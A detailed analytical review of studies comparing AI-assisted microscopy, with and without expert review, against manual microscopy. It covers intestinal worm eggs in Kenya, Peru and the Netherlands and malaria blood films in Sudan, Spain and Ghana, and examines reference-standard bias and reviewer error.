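Three neural networks analysed the scan in turn. The first detected suspicious objects, and the second classified each one as *Ascaris*, whipworm, hookworm or artefact. The third searched all the objects classified as artefacts for hookworm eggs that had started to disintegrate. Kinyua later judged a selection of the objects on screen. The team had collected the last samples in April 2021 and ran the software on a 2022 version of MATLAB, so he is unlikely to have remembered the smears.

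The same person did the manual reading at the microscope and checked the AI's results on screen, so a difference in skill between readers can't explain the results. But the study can't show how much the benefit varies between reviewers. That requires studies with several readers, such as a Dutch one in which technicians read the same slides with and without AI.

### Why review could add infections

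The software's egg threshold was 0.9 when it worked alone and 0.5 when Kinyua checked its finds. For disintegrated hookworm eggs, the thresholds were 0.99 and 0.96. Working alone, the software therefore classed an object with an egg score of 0.7 as an artefact, but the same object made the smear positive if Kinyua accepted it as an egg.

By the formula given earlier, review can only lower sensitivity. This was also true in Kenya for the objects Kinyua was shown, and sensitivity rose only relative to the software's result at stricter thresholds. The software could hardly have used the lower thresholds alone, because many of the objects they flagged were false positives. Kinyua spent five seconds per object and a minute per smear, which works out to about 12 objects per smear, and most smears had no eggs.

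AI alone and expert-verified AI therefore differ in both the threshold used and whether a person checks the results. The published tables don't show how many infected smears had a real egg among the objects on Kinyua's screen, so readers can't separate the eggs he dismissed from those he never saw.

The main results, with sensitivity before the slash and specificity after it, were:

| Method | *Ascaris* | Whipworm | Hookworm | Expert's time per smear |
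|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual microscopy | 50.0% / 100% | 31.2% / 100% | 77.8% / 100% | not reported |
| AI alone | 50.0% / 99.0% | 84.4% / 98.4% | 87.8% / 97.4% | none |
| Expert-verified AI | 100% / 99.3% | 93.8% / 99.3% | 92.2% / 98.2% | about 1 minute |

Von Bahr and colleagues report in their abstract that AI alone had a sensitivity of 87.4 percent for hookworm, but the counts behind the table support a figure of 87.8 percent.

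The reference standard classed 6 smears as infected with *Ascaris*, 32 with whipworm and 90 with hookworm. Combining these totals with the percentages and with the number of smears each method called positive gives the number of errors. The following counts are arithmetic from the published tables, not figures that the team reported:

| | Missed: manual | Missed: AI alone | Missed: expert-verified | False positives: AI alone | False positives: expert-verified |
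|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ascaris* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Whipworm | 22 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Hookworm | 20 | 11 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| All | 45 | 19 | 9 | 34 | 21 |

Kinyua's review removed at least 13 of the software's 34 false positives. It may have removed more, because he could also add new false positives by accepting low-scoring debris that the software alone had ignored.

AI checked by an expert was slightly more sensitive than AI alone for each species, detecting three more infections with *Ascaris*, three more with whipworm and four more with hookworm. None of these differences would be statistically significant, even if Kinyua never rejected an infection that the software had found by itself. The gain over manual microscopy was much larger, and von Bahr and colleagues found it significant for whipworm and hookworm.

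For a rare parasite, even a specificity above 99 percent can leave many doubtful positives. Expert-verified AI reported *Ascaris* in 11 smears, and five of these reports were wrong by the reference standard. These errors nearly double the apparent share of infected children, from 0.9 to 1.6 percent. Ward, Roose and colleagues (2024) explain in *A comprehensive evaluation of an artificial intelligence based digital pathology* that control programmes use this share to decide how often to hand out deworming tablets. At such low levels the extra *Ascaris* reports would probably not change that decision, but similar errors could change it in a district close to a treatment threshold.

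### Eggs the earlier software never showed anyone

An earlier study at the same hospital led to the network for disintegrated hookworm eggs. In *Diagnosis of soil-transmitted helminth infections with digital mobile microscopy and artificial intelligence*, Lundin, Suutala and colleagues (2024) tested only the detector and the classifier, on 792 smears that Kinyua had also read by microscope. The software alone missed hookworm in 33 of the 140 smears in which he had found it. The researchers looked at the scans of those 33 smears and saw partly disintegrated eggs in 15.

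In the newer study, von Bahr and colleagues calculated the hookworm results both with and without the extra network. The counts of infections and false positives are again arithmetic:

| Hookworm | Infections found, of 90 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, without the extra network | 50 | 10 |
| Expert-verified, without the extra network | 55 | 8 |
| AI alone, with the extra network | 79 | 16 |
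| Expert-verified, with the extra network | 83 | 11 |

Without the extra network, Kinyua's review found only five more hookworm infections than AI alone. The review still missed 35, although he had seen hookworm eggs under the microscope in at least 15 of those smears. Adding the network raised the number of infections found after review by 28, so it improved hookworm detection far more than the human check did.

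This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Some of the 90 infections count as real only because the extra network flagged them, and the older software's own findings could not be added to the list in the same way. The network was also trained on smears made at the same hospital and scanned with the same type of scanner, so the same settings may work less well on another laboratory's slides, as happened in Bern.

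### How the expert's verdicts shaped the reference standard

A smear counted as infected if Kinyua had seen eggs under the microscope, or if he and a second expert, Kevan Osundwa, independently accepted the same object on screen as an egg. All other smears counted as uninfected.

If Kinyua overlooked an egg at the microscope and then wrongly rejected it on screen, the smear would count as uninfected and the rejection as correct, even if Osundwa had accepted the egg. A wrong rejection on screen could count as a miss only if Kinyua had already found that kind of egg in the smear by microscope.

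Expert-verified AI therefore could not miss any of the 45 infections that microscopy had missed, because each was included only because Kinyua had accepted an egg on screen. AI alone could miss them. If the software counted an object as an egg and Kinyua rejected it, the smear was negative under the reference standard unless something else in it showed an infection. This favours expert-verified AI in the same comparison that makes it look better than AI alone.

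A less circular way to compare expert-verified AI with microscopy is to take the infections that each found and ask how many the other found too. The published totals allow this:

| | Found by microscope, and also by expert-verified AI | Found by expert-verified AI, and also by microscope |
|---|---|---|
| *Ascaris* | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Whipworm | 8 of 10 | 8 of 30 |
| Hookworm | 63 of 70 | 63 of 83 |

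On this measure, expert-verified AI found 80 percent of whipworm infections instead of 94 percent, and 90 percent of hookworm infections instead of 92 percent. It still did better than microscopy, which found 27 percent of whipworm infections and 76 percent of hookworm infections. The whipworm figures come from very few smears, but the gap between the methods is too wide to be explained by the reference standard alone.

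Expert-verified AI's advantage is less certain for hookworm. It found 20 hookworm infections that microscopy missed, and microscopy found seven that it missed. These counts give a p-value of 0.019, the same as von Bahr and colleagues report. If only three of the 20 were false positives, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

The seven misses may not all be real either. The team assumed that Kinyua never mistook debris for an egg at the microscope, which is why manual microscopy has a specificity of 100 percent. Specialists do consider eggs on Kato-Katz smears reliable evidence of infection. But if he had wrongly reported hookworm in 1 percent of the uninfected smears, he would have recorded about six false infections, enough to account for nearly all seven misses.

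Kinyua also helped two researchers label the training images for the extra hookworm network, so his idea of what a decaying hookworm egg looks like influenced the software, the review and the reference standard. Osundwa's confirmation gives some protection against a mistake shared by all three, but only for objects that Kinyua accepted.

### Is an egg on the screen hard to miss?

In *AI-supported Microscopy Enhances the Detection of Intestinal Parasitic Infections in Primary Healthcare*, the team's own post about the study, von Bahr says that an egg becomes "almost impossible to miss" once the software shows it to the expert. His example is a smear with two whipworm eggs. An expert at the microscope would have had to search more than 100 fields of view to find them. The software narrowed the smear down to four objects, including both eggs.

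This is plausible for a clear whipworm egg, which has a distinctive shape, but the study could hardly have shown otherwise, because the only misses it could detect were the nine in smears where Kinyua had seen eggs by microscope. Nobody has published whether those eggs appeared on his screen. They may have been out of focus, too decayed for the software to select, or on the screen and wrongly dismissed.

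In infected smears, AI alone counted significantly more hookworm eggs than expert-verified AI did, so Kinyua must have rejected objects that the software had confidently classified as hookworm eggs. They could have been debris or eggs too decayed for him to recognise. The study had no independent egg count to show which they were, and rejecting a few real eggs would rarely change the result for a smear that contained many.

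The team could check the claim with images it already has. Experts who had not taken part could label every object that the software sent to Kinyua, without knowing his verdicts. His error rate would be the share he rejected of the objects they agreed were eggs.

### The findings that the second expert did not confirm

By the study's definitions, in all 21 false positives of expert-verified AI, Kinyua accepted an egg on screen that Osundwa did not confirm, and Kinyua had seen no egg of that species under the microscope. Nobody knows which expert was right in each case.

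Microscopy had missed 66 of the infections that Kinyua reported from the screen. Osundwa confirmed 45 of them and left 21 unconfirmed:

| | Reported from the screen only | Confirmed by the second expert |
|---|---|---|
| *Ascaris* | 8 | 3 |
| Whipworm | 27 | 22 |
| Hookworm | 31 | 20 |

The two experts thus disagreed on about a third of the extra findings, which are the main reason to use the software. Some disagreement is to be expected, because half of the *Ascaris* infections were identified from a single verified egg. *Variability of interobserver interpretation of selected helminth ova*, a study from the Philippines, also lists misidentification of eggs among the known weaknesses of Kato-Katz smears.

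Some of the 21 may have been wrong clicks, and von Bahr and colleagues required a second expert partly to guard against these. At 12 objects per smear, Kinyua made roughly 8,400 judgements, so one mistaken acceptance in 400 would produce all 21. Others may have been real eggs that Osundwa failed to recognise, in which case the true specificity of expert-verified AI is higher than the published figure.

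The earlier study found a similar pattern. The software alone reported 108 infections that Kinyua had not found by microscope, and reviewers confirmed 79 of them on the scans. They confirmed 59 of 64 whipworm infections, but only 15 of 30 hookworm infections and 5 of 14 *Ascaris* infections. Lundin and colleagues list Kinyua among the reviewers in their methods section, but in their results section they describe the reviewers as researchers working independently of him. In both studies, whipworm findings were the most likely to be confirmed, so a programme might save effort by sending only *Ascaris* and hookworm findings to a second expert.

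### Smears that changed before the scan

Kinyua always read the smear before it was scanned, and the glycerol continued to act on it in the meantime. Glycerol makes debris more transparent, which can reveal whipworm and *Ascaris* eggs, but it also destroys hookworm eggs. The order of reading may therefore have made whipworm easier for the software to detect and hookworm harder. Von Bahr and colleagues suggest that the clearing of debris may explain some of the extra whipworm infections.

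It probably doesn't explain most of them. Kinyua also read the smears first in the earlier study, where he found 172 (74 percent) of the 231 whipworm infections detected by him or in the reviewed scans. In the newer study, he found 31 percent. The earlier smears had many more eggs. Those positive by both methods averaged 11 whipworm eggs by microscope, while only four of the whipworm smears in the newer study had more than four eggs by any method. A person who searches a whole smear for one or two eggs can easily miss them, whether or not the smear has cleared.

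Another 60 smears, seven of them positive by microscopy, had no usable scan, usually because nobody was available to operate the scanner or because the image never reached the server. Leaving these smears out is fair when comparing accuracy, but a programme that relied on scans would have missed those seven infections unless it collected new samples. That is almost as many as the nine infections that expert-verified AI missed among the 704 smears.

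The one minute of expert time also leaves out the technician's work of loading and focusing each smear. A complete local analysis would take 11 to 16 minutes, according to von Bahr and colleagues, mostly for scanning and computer processing. In the study, sending the images over the mobile network took another 10 to 20 minutes. The expert can work from another location and doesn't have to finish before the hookworm eggs disappear.

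### Peru, and a trial with a stricter reference standard

Cure-Bolt, Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based digital pathology for the detection and quantification of soil-transmitted helminths*, tested a different system on stool from 510 children in the Peruvian Amazon. They made two smears from each sample, read one by microscope and scanned the other. Parasitologists in Peru, Uganda and Ethiopia checked only the suspected eggs the software flagged, so the team could not count the eggs it missed. Half an hour after preparation, expert-verified AI found *Ascaris* in 49.8 percent of samples and microscopy in 37.6 percent. The two methods did about equally well for whipworm, and hookworm was too rare to compare.

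In this study, a positive result from any method counted as a true infection, so by definition no method could have a false positive. If a method mistakenly reported *Ascaris*, the error would raise that method's sensitivity and lower the others'. The published sensitivities were 77 percent for expert-verified AI and 57 percent for microscopy. If a third of the 89 samples that were positive for *Ascaris* by AI but not by microscopy were mistakes, as the Kenyan disagreements might suggest, the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 12. Three rounds of checking make so many mistakes unlikely, so the software's advantage for *Ascaris* is probably real. But the size of that advantage affects treatment, because Cure-Bolt and colleagues conclude from the AI results that children in the region should receive deworming tablets twice a year.

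Ward and colleagues have designed a trial of this system in Ethiopia and Uganda that avoids most of these problems. One technician will search every image of each smear for eggs, regardless of what the software flagged, a second will check the result, and a third will settle disagreements. This should reveal eggs that the software didn't flag and eggs that a reviewer wrongly rejected, but not eggs that are missing from the images. The team will also randomize whether microscopy or the scanner comes first.

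The trial will also measure the human check separately. At least two microscopists will review the same AI results for 90 smears, and the team expects them to agree at least 99 percent of the time. That is a demanding target, since Kinyua and Osundwa disagreed on up to 21 of 704 smears, or 3 percent, even without counting objects that only Osundwa accepted. The team will also calculate accuracy with a shortened review and with no review, which would show how much accuracy the reviewer's time adds.

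*An artificial intelligence-powered digital pathology platform to support large-scale deworming programs* (2026) describes the current version of the system. Reviewers see nine possible eggs at a time. They can open the full image around each one and change the focus, which helps with the blurred eggs and larvae that caused problems in other laboratories. The developers expect review mainly to remove false positives, and they warn that reviewers may label eggs less consistently as they tire during long sessions. At publication, they had tested the new version's software only on smears already known to contain eggs, and the trial in Ethiopia and Uganda was still under way.

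## The Netherlands: technicians with and without AI on the same slides

In Kenya, the results of expert-verified AI depended on one reviewer. *Development and validation of the AI-predictive ParaScout in-vitro diagnostic (IVD) system* (Feoktistov, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) used four reviewers and compared their results with those of four expert technicians who read the same 50 slides under a microscope. The technicians at the microscope missed 16 findings and the reviewers missed three. The software had flagged all three, so the study shows how often reviewers reject a real parasite, which neither ARUP nor Bern measured.

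Leven Vision, a startup in Leiden, developed ParaScout with Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. ParaScout uses the same model of scanner as the Bern laboratory, but its own software. The version in the study recognised the eggs or larvae of 15 kinds of worm and no protozoa. Leven Vision trained it on 92,757 labelled images. A scan takes about six minutes, and the results are ready about six minutes later.

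The study used 50 stool specimens preserved in formalin, 45 of which contained worms. Sixteen of the 50 were left over from external quality assessment (proficiency testing), eight were uninfected stools with purified eggs added, and 26 came from teaching collections in Leiden and Rotterdam. The reference standard therefore didn't depend on the reviewers' verdicts, unlike the one in Kenya. None of the readers knew what the specimens contained.

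The team made one wet mount from each specimen and sealed it with nail polish. The technicians from three Dutch centres of expertise who worked at the microscope each read all 50 slides in one day. Four technicians from the same centres then judged the objects that the software had scored above 0.6. Feoktistov and colleagues don't say whether these were the same four people who had read the slides at the microscope. If they were, some may have remembered a slide. Otherwise, differences in skill may have affected the comparison.

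The slides changed very little. The team scanned them before and after the microscope reading, and the software detected the same species both times on each of the 50.

### From 50 slides to 3,000 results

Each reader had to decide which of the 15 kinds of worm were present on each slide. That gave 750 results per reader and 3,000 for all four. The 45 infected specimens had 63 infections in total, counting a specimen with both hookworm and whipworm as two. The four readers should therefore have reported 252 positive results and 2,748 negative ones.

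| | Correct positives | False negatives | Correct negatives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | 236 | 16 | 2,737 | 11 | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| AI with review | 249 | 3 | 2,744 | 4 | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The microscope reading has a sensitivity of 236 out of 252 and a specificity of 2,737 out of 2,748. These specificities are not comparable with the 45 percent that Aupaix and colleagues reported for the KU-F40, because that figure counts whole samples, while here each sample without parasites gives 15 chances for a false positive. If false positives occurred independently and equally often on every kind of slide, about 2 percent of uninfected patients would get at least one from the reviewers, compared with 6 percent from the microscope reading. The true shares are probably lower, because many of the false positives were real eggs that were misidentified,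 which cannot happen on an uninfected slide.

The 252 findings are also 63 parasites counted four times each, so they aren't all independent tests. The 16 misses at the microscope involved at least six of the 63 parasites, so one unusually difficult slide can't explain them. The three misses after review all seem to come from one egg. One difficult parasite out of 63 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.5 percent.

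### What the technicians missed at the microscope

The technicians missed *Strongyloides* in 5 of 16 chances, hookworm in 4 of 40, *Taenia* in 3 of 40, *Schistosoma japonicum* in 1 of 12 and *Capillaria* in 3 of 4. Three of the four technicians mistook *Capillaria* for whipworm, a related worm, and each mistake counted as both a missed *Capillaria* and a false whipworm.

Every miss was in one of the 13 specimens with more than one species, and the missed species always had fewer than five eggs or larvae on the slide. The other 32 infected specimens had one species each, and the technicians found it all 128 times. In the mixed specimens, they made 108 of 124 possible detections, or 87 percent. Technicians may search less carefully after finding one worm, but the second species may also have been harder to find because it had so few eggs or larvae.

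The study therefore doesn't show that reviewed AI finds more than an expert at a microscope when a patient has a single infection. Missing a second worm can still matter, because *Strongyloides*, which the technicians missed most often apart from *Capillaria*, can cause severe disease.

The conditions may have been harder than usual for the microscope readers. Reading fifty slides in a day left them less than ten minutes for each, and their microscopes had no eyepiece scale for measuring eggs. Feoktistov and colleagues think the missing scale contributed to some of the errors. It could explain why technicians twice mistook *S. japonicum* eggs for hookworm, but it is less likely to explain why they overlooked *Strongyloides* larvae.

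However, the technicians in this study were experts. Erasmus MC's project page, *AI-powered automated microscopy for PARAsite DETECTion*, puts the false-negative rate of manual microscopy above 10 percent, compared with 6.3 percent here. Routine laboratories may well do worse than these experts. *Identification of gaps in the performance of routine microscopy* used the Dutch quality assessment scheme to look for their weaknesses. ParaScout might help such laboratories more, but their reviewers would probably also make more mistakes when reviewing on screen.

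### What the software got wrong and what the reviewers got wrong

Without review, the software confused hookworm eggs with *Ascaris* eggs that had lost their bumpy outer coat. It also mixed up species of *Schistosoma*, whose identifying spine isn't always visible, and mistook artefacts for *Strongyloides* larvae. Reviewers corrected most of these errors, leaving four false positives, an average of one per reviewer over 50 slides.

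At least one of the four was probably the reviewer's own error. Feoktistov and colleagues think someone clicked the wrong name in the species list. Such slips have nothing to do with skill, and a second look before the result goes out would catch many of them.

The software's labels may have helped the reviewers too. Three of four technicians had mistaken *Capillaria* for whipworm at the microscope, but nobody missed it on screen. The reviewers had to confirm or reject each object as a particular species, so a correct label could have suggested a species they wouldn't have thought of, and a wrong label could mislead them.

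At the 0.6 threshold, the software flagged every species present on every slide, so all three false negatives were reviewer errors. They all involved a single egg of *Hymenolepis diminuta*, a rat tapeworm that occasionally infects people. Three reviewers dismissed the egg as an artefact, probably because the image was too blurred.

None of the four technicians had missed *H. diminuta* at the microscope. At least for this egg, they did better at the microscope than on the screen, most likely because a technician can refocus a microscope. In *AI-supported Microscopy Enhances the Detection of Intestinal Parasitic Infections in Primary Healthcare*, Von Bahr remarks that an egg is "almost impossible to miss" once the software shows it to an expert. This is therefore too optimistic for blurred images.

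### Images too blurred to judge

Reviewers could classify an image as a parasite, an artefact or, if it wasn't sharp enough, "needs manual re-examination", which means that someone should look at the glass slide under a microscope. This last option lets a reviewer avoid both accepting debris and rejecting a real egg, but only if they recognise that the image is inadequate. The three reviewers who rejected the *H. diminuta* egg didn't use it.

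In infected specimens, an average of 10.7 percent of the objects flagged as possible worms were too blurred to confirm on screen, with a range of 4.7 to 15.9 percent. If this range reflects differences between reviewers, some judged objects too blurred more than three times as often as others, and reviewers in a laboratory would need to agree on when an image is clear enough.

Blur matters most when a slide has only one egg. ParaScout's sealed slides help here because the technician can return to the scanned slide instead of making a fresh one as ARUP does.

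Feoktistov and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 percent of all patients' samples would need the microscope. They reason that only a few percent of samples in rich countries are positive, and about a tenth of those would need a second look. If 30 of 1,000 samples were infected, about three would need the microscope.

But uninfected samples also contain blurred debris. If reviewers were unsure about something on 5 percent of the other 970 slides, they would send another 48 or 49 to the microscope. This share will probably determine most of the extra work, but the study had five uninfected samples, far too few to estimate it.

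Feoktistov and colleagues also don't explain in the main article how they scored a species when a reviewer deferred on its only egg. All 3,000 results were either positive or negative. If they counted the species as found, the 98.8 percent includes some infections that the reviewer couldn't confirm on screen.

The team expects fewer blurred images in routine use because it made its slides directly from stool, whereas laboratories usually concentrate the stool first. Concentration removes large debris and leaves a thinner layer in which fewer objects overlap. This should help but may not solve the problem, since Büschlen and colleagues used concentrated stool on the same model of scanner and still had trouble focusing on *Strongyloides* larvae.

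### Testing on specimens used for training

The study's most serious weakness is that the software had been trained on stool from the same 50 specimens. These made up only a small part of the training material, and the team prepared new slides for the test. But eggs from one specimen share the same preservative, age and surrounding debris, so a network trained on some of them may recognise the others more easily than eggs from a new patient.

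The overlap probably matters most for rare worms. Only one test specimen contained *Capillaria*, for example. If Leven Vision had few other sources of *Capillaria* eggs, the network may have learned to recognize them largely from the same specimen on which it later outperformed three experts. The human readers could have had a similar advantage, because many people examine teaching specimens, but the study provides no way to compare the two effects.

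Feoktistov and colleagues call the 0.6 threshold predefined, but they also used the software's results on the test slides to confirm that it produced no false negatives. If the software had missed a worm at 0.6, they could have lowered the threshold until it didn't. Its perfect detection on these slides is therefore weak evidence of how much it will detect on others. At Bern, the default settings of different software hid most of the *Schistosoma mansoni* infections.

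With the software's sensitivity at 100 percent, the combined figure of 98.8 percent is also the reviewers' sensitivity, by the formula given earlier. If the software detected 95 percent of findings on new specimens and the reviewers' sensitivity stayed the same, the combined figure would be 93.9 percent, about what the technicians achieved at the microscope. If the software detected less than 94.8 percent, reviewed AI would do worse than the technicians did.

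The reviewers' figure may not hold in routine work either, because 90 percent of the slides were positive, an even larger share than in Mayo's study. The team also published no reading times for the review, so it is unclear how much labour the system would save.

The people who built ParaScout helped to evaluate it. Feoktistov works for Leven Vision, and his co-author Chris Tieken is the contact in *(Senior) Business Developer*, the company's job advertisement for someone to sell the platform to laboratories. Erasmus MC was a development partner and also supplied specimens and expert readers. Using technicians from two other centres reduces the risk of bias in the readings, but not in the choice of specimens or threshold.

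### The study still under way

Feoktistov and colleagues acknowledge that a full clinical validation needs a prospective study, in which the laboratory tests patients' specimens as they arrive. Their prospective study is still running because few Dutch patients have worms. Erasmus MC plans to validate the finished product against manual examination in laboratories certified to ISO 15189, the international quality standard for medical laboratories.

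Testing on specimens from new patients would avoid the overlap with the training material, as long as nobody trains the software on them first. It would also show how many false alarms reviewers face on uninfected slides and how often they send those slides to the microscope. If technicians also read every slide in full, the study could reveal worms that the software missed. The team would have to settle on the threshold and software version beforehand. It has already replaced the version in the published study with newer ones, which also cover protozoa.

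The study will need to be large. If 3 percent of patients are infected, the team would need about 2,100 patients to collect 63 infections, the number of findings in the first study. They would need roughly 220 infections, or more than 7,000 patients, for an 80 percent chance of confirming a difference in sensitivity as large as the published one. The technicians missed nothing on slides with a single species, so the real difference among ordinary patients could be smaller, which would require an even larger study.

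## Malaria blood films: automated readers and the technician's correction

In the Dutch study, a single egg made a slide positive if a reviewer accepted it. Malaria software usually needs more than one suspected parasite to call a film positive, because a drop of blood contains so many cells that even a very accurate program mistakes some harmless ones for parasites. The software therefore counts the suspected parasites and compares the total with the number expected on an uninfected film. In the two studies that report results after a technician's review, the reviewers looked only at films the software had marked as suspicious or uncertain.

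### Thick films and thin films

For a thick film, a technician lets a drop of blood dry in a patch several cells deep. The stain bursts the red cells and leaves the white cells, the platelets and any parasites, so each microscope field covers a lot of blood and light infections are easier to find than on a thin film. For a thin film, the technician smears the blood into a single layer and fixes it. This keeps the red cells whole with the parasites inside them, which makes it easier to tell the species apart.

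The species affects treatment. *Plasmodium falciparum* is much more often fatal than the other species, while *P. vivax* and *P. ovale* leave dormant forms in the liver that need separate treatment. Doctors also use the number of parasites per microlitre of blood to judge how severe an infection is and whether a drug is working.

The look-alikes in blood are much smaller than those in stool. Platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, are about as large as young parasites and stain similarly. On a thin film most platelets lie between the red cells, but a platelet or a speck of dried stain on top of a red cell can look like a parasite inside it. A thick film has no whole red cells left, so a reader can't see whether a dot was inside one. Parasites can also look like debris. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022), in *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for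 malaria diagnosis*, point out that after drug treatment, young parasites on a thick film often appear as plain dark dots.

Some developers use fluorescent dyes to avoid this problem. The experimental reader in *Development of a quantitative, portable, and automated fluorescent blue-ray device-based malaria diagnostic* removes platelets before staining and counts a red cell as infected only if it contains a glowing spot of 1 to 10 square micrometres. Octopi, a low-cost automated microscope from Stanford University, uses a dye whose colour depends on whether it binds to DNA or RNA. According to The Scientist, the resulting colour shift in parasites distinguishes them from platelets.

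### From suspected parasites to a result

EasyScan GO, a device built by the microscope maker Motic, reads thick films that a technician has prepared and stained in the usual way. *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The device photographs 144 fields, which together contain at least a tenth of a microlitre of blood, at several depths. The software picks out candidate objects, discards most of them with a fast classifier, and passes the rest to a neural network that separates parasites from look-alikes. It classes the film as positive if the ratio of suspected parasites to white cells exceeds a preset threshold. The report includes small images of the suspected parasites, and a technician can click on one to see the whole field.

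miLab, made by the South Korean company Noul, also prepares the film. It smears and stains 5 microlitres of blood, scans about 200,000 red cells, and shows the suspected infected cells on its screen after about 20 minutes.

### Why false alarms limit detection

A microlitre of blood contains about 5 million red cells, so software that mistakes one healthy cell in 100,000 for a parasite reports about 50 false parasites per microlitre. According to Delahunt and colleagues, the World Health Organization's test for microscopists implies that a reader should detect infections of about 100 parasites per microlitre, and experts routinely detect 50.

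Accuracy figures from heavily infected patients can hide a high proportion of false detections in lightly infected ones. Delahunt and colleagues give the example of software whose detections are 99 percent correct in patients with 10,000 parasites per microlitre. It reports about 100 false parasites per microlitre, so in a patient with only 100 real parasites per microlitre, half of its detections would be false.

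If every film had exactly 100 false parasites per microlitre, the software could simply subtract them. The difficulty is that the number varies from patient to patient. To keep specificity at 95 percent, the threshold must be 1.65 standard deviations above the average false-positive rate, assuming the rates follow a bell curve. An infected patient's film may be unusually clean, with a rate 1.65 standard deviations below the average. Real parasites must then make up the whole difference, which gives the estimate that Delahunt and colleagues use:

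detection limit = 3.3 × standard deviation of the false-positive rate ÷ share of real parasites detected

The following example uses invented figures for two clinics, with software that detects 80 percent of real parasites:

| Per microlitre of blood | Clinic with clean films | Clinic with dirtier films |
|---|---|---|
| Average false parasites | 100 | 130 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 60 |
| Threshold for 95% specificity | 133 | 229 |
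| Detection limit | 83 | 248 |

If the second clinic used the first clinic's threshold of 133, the software would call about half of its uninfected patients positive. Raising the threshold to 229 solves this, but the software then misses many infections below about 250 parasites per microlitre.

A technician could solve this problem by rejecting the false parasites one at a time. If the device scans a tenth of a microlitre, an average uninfected film at the second clinic has 13 false parasites. At five seconds each, the pace of the reviewer in Kenya, the technician could reject them in about a minute. If one confirmed parasite were enough for a positive result, the detection limit would depend mainly on how much blood the device scanned. The software would then show the technician at least one real parasite in 95 percent of patients with about 38 parasites per microlitre.

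This would work only if the technician could recognise a single parasite from a small image and saw the suspected parasites from every film, including films below the threshold. Reviewing only the films above the threshold removes false positives but doesn't change the detection limit.

### Sudan: the same patients before and after review

*Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* (Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest comparison. In late 2020, the researchers enrolled 100 patients who tested positive for malaria by routine microscopy and 90 who tested negative, at two health centres in rural Omdurman. The reference standard was nested PCR, a sensitive test for parasite DNA.

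miLab called each film either negative or "suspected". The operators then looked at the images of the suspected films and classified each film as positive or negative. They didn't review the films that the software had called negative.

| | Infections found, of 112 | False positives, of 78 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 102 | 26 | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| After the operator's review | 101 | 3 | 90.2% | 96.2% |
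| Expert microscopy | 100 | 0 | 89.3% | 100% |

The operators removed 23 of 26 false positives and wrongly rejected one true infection. Abdel Hamid and colleagues call this "expert intervention", but the reviewers were the machine's operators, who had received online training. The result is more encouraging if they weren't expert microscopists.

However, most of the infections were heavy. Those the expert saw under the microscope had at least 351 parasites per microlitre, with a geometric mean of 17,657. At that mean density, a scan of 200,000 red cells contains about 700 parasites, so an operator could overlook most of them and still get the right result. The study is much weaker evidence of how well operators would recognise the only parasite on a film.

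Ten of the 11 infections still missed after review were on films the software had classified as negative. Expert microscopy missed 12 infections, so many of these ten probably had too few parasites for a person to find either.

This version of miLab could not tell species apart, so the study doesn't measure the software's species errors. The expert microscopist recorded no mixed infections, although PCR found both *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax* in 18 patients.

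### Spain: an expert for the uncertain films

Martín-Ramírez, Lanza-Suárez and colleagues (2026) later tested a version of miLab with a third possible result, "review needed", in *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*. They used 400 blood samples from travellers and migrants between 2021 and 2024, again with PCR as the reference standard. The device gave no usable result for 50 samples, possibly because some had taken several days to reach the laboratory.

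Of the other 350, the software classified 156 as positive and 131 as negative, and flagged 63 for review. An expert microscopist accepted 26 of the 63 as positive and rejected the other 37. The expert correctly rejected all 25 that were negative by PCR, but also rejected 12 of the 38 that contained parasite DNA.

The study gives accuracy only after this review, but its counts also show what would have happened without it:

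| Treatment of "review needed" results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All count as negative | 53.7% | 95.4% |
| All count as positive | 67.0% | 56.9% |
| The expert decides | 62.8% | 95.4% |

The expert added 26 infections to the software's positives without adding a false positive. A microscopist had missed six of the 26 on an ordinary thin film.

An expert decided 18 percent of the valid miLab results in the study by Martín-Ramírez and colleagues, who nevertheless conclude that miLab was as sensitive as conventional microscopy "without the need for expert microscopists". Without the expert, the laboratory would have either missed 26 more infections or reported 25 more false positives.

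Conventional microscopy had a sensitivity of 62.1 percent and also missed 90 of the 106 infections missing from miLab's final results, so miLab's low sensitivity doesn't mean that it missed a third of the infections a person could see. The 12 infections that the expert rejected may have had no recognisable parasite on the screen. The comparison would have been harder for miLab if the laboratory had also read thick films, which are better for light infections.

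Review was less effective at correcting the species. Of 175 single-species infections that the device detected, 13 had the wrong species in the final results. The software has no classes for *P. ovale* or *P. malariae*, and it misidentified some of these infections with high confidence. The expert correctly identified three *P. ovale* infections and one *P. malariae* infection among the uncertain films, but did not review two other *P. ovale* infections that the software had reported as mixtures of *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax*.

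According to the published counts, the software on its own labelled seven films *P. vivax*, but PCR did not find that species in any of them. Most of these errors came from the 2021 version, which misclassified the sexual stages of *P. falciparum* as *P. vivax*. Nine of 11 real *P. vivax* infections ended up as negative, including four that the microscopist had identified on an ordinary film. A laboratory that reviews only the results the software flags as uncertain will leave errors like these uncorrected.

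### Ghana: fewer false alarms, but heavy infections missed

Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*, found far fewer false positives. They tested 300 patients with fever in and around Kumasi between August 2024 and June 2025. Against nested PCR, miLab had a sensitivity of 94.2 percent (98 of 104) and a specificity of 99.0 percent (194 of 196). Two routine microscopists, who read ordinary films from the same patients, had sensitivities of 87.5 and 59.6 percent.

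These figures probably describe the software alone, because Addae and colleagues say there was little opportunity for a person to correct it. There is some doubt, because they also write that experts confirm miLab's results in its image viewer. If nobody reviewed the results, reviewing the positive films could have corrected at most two false positives, because the other six errors were missed infections.

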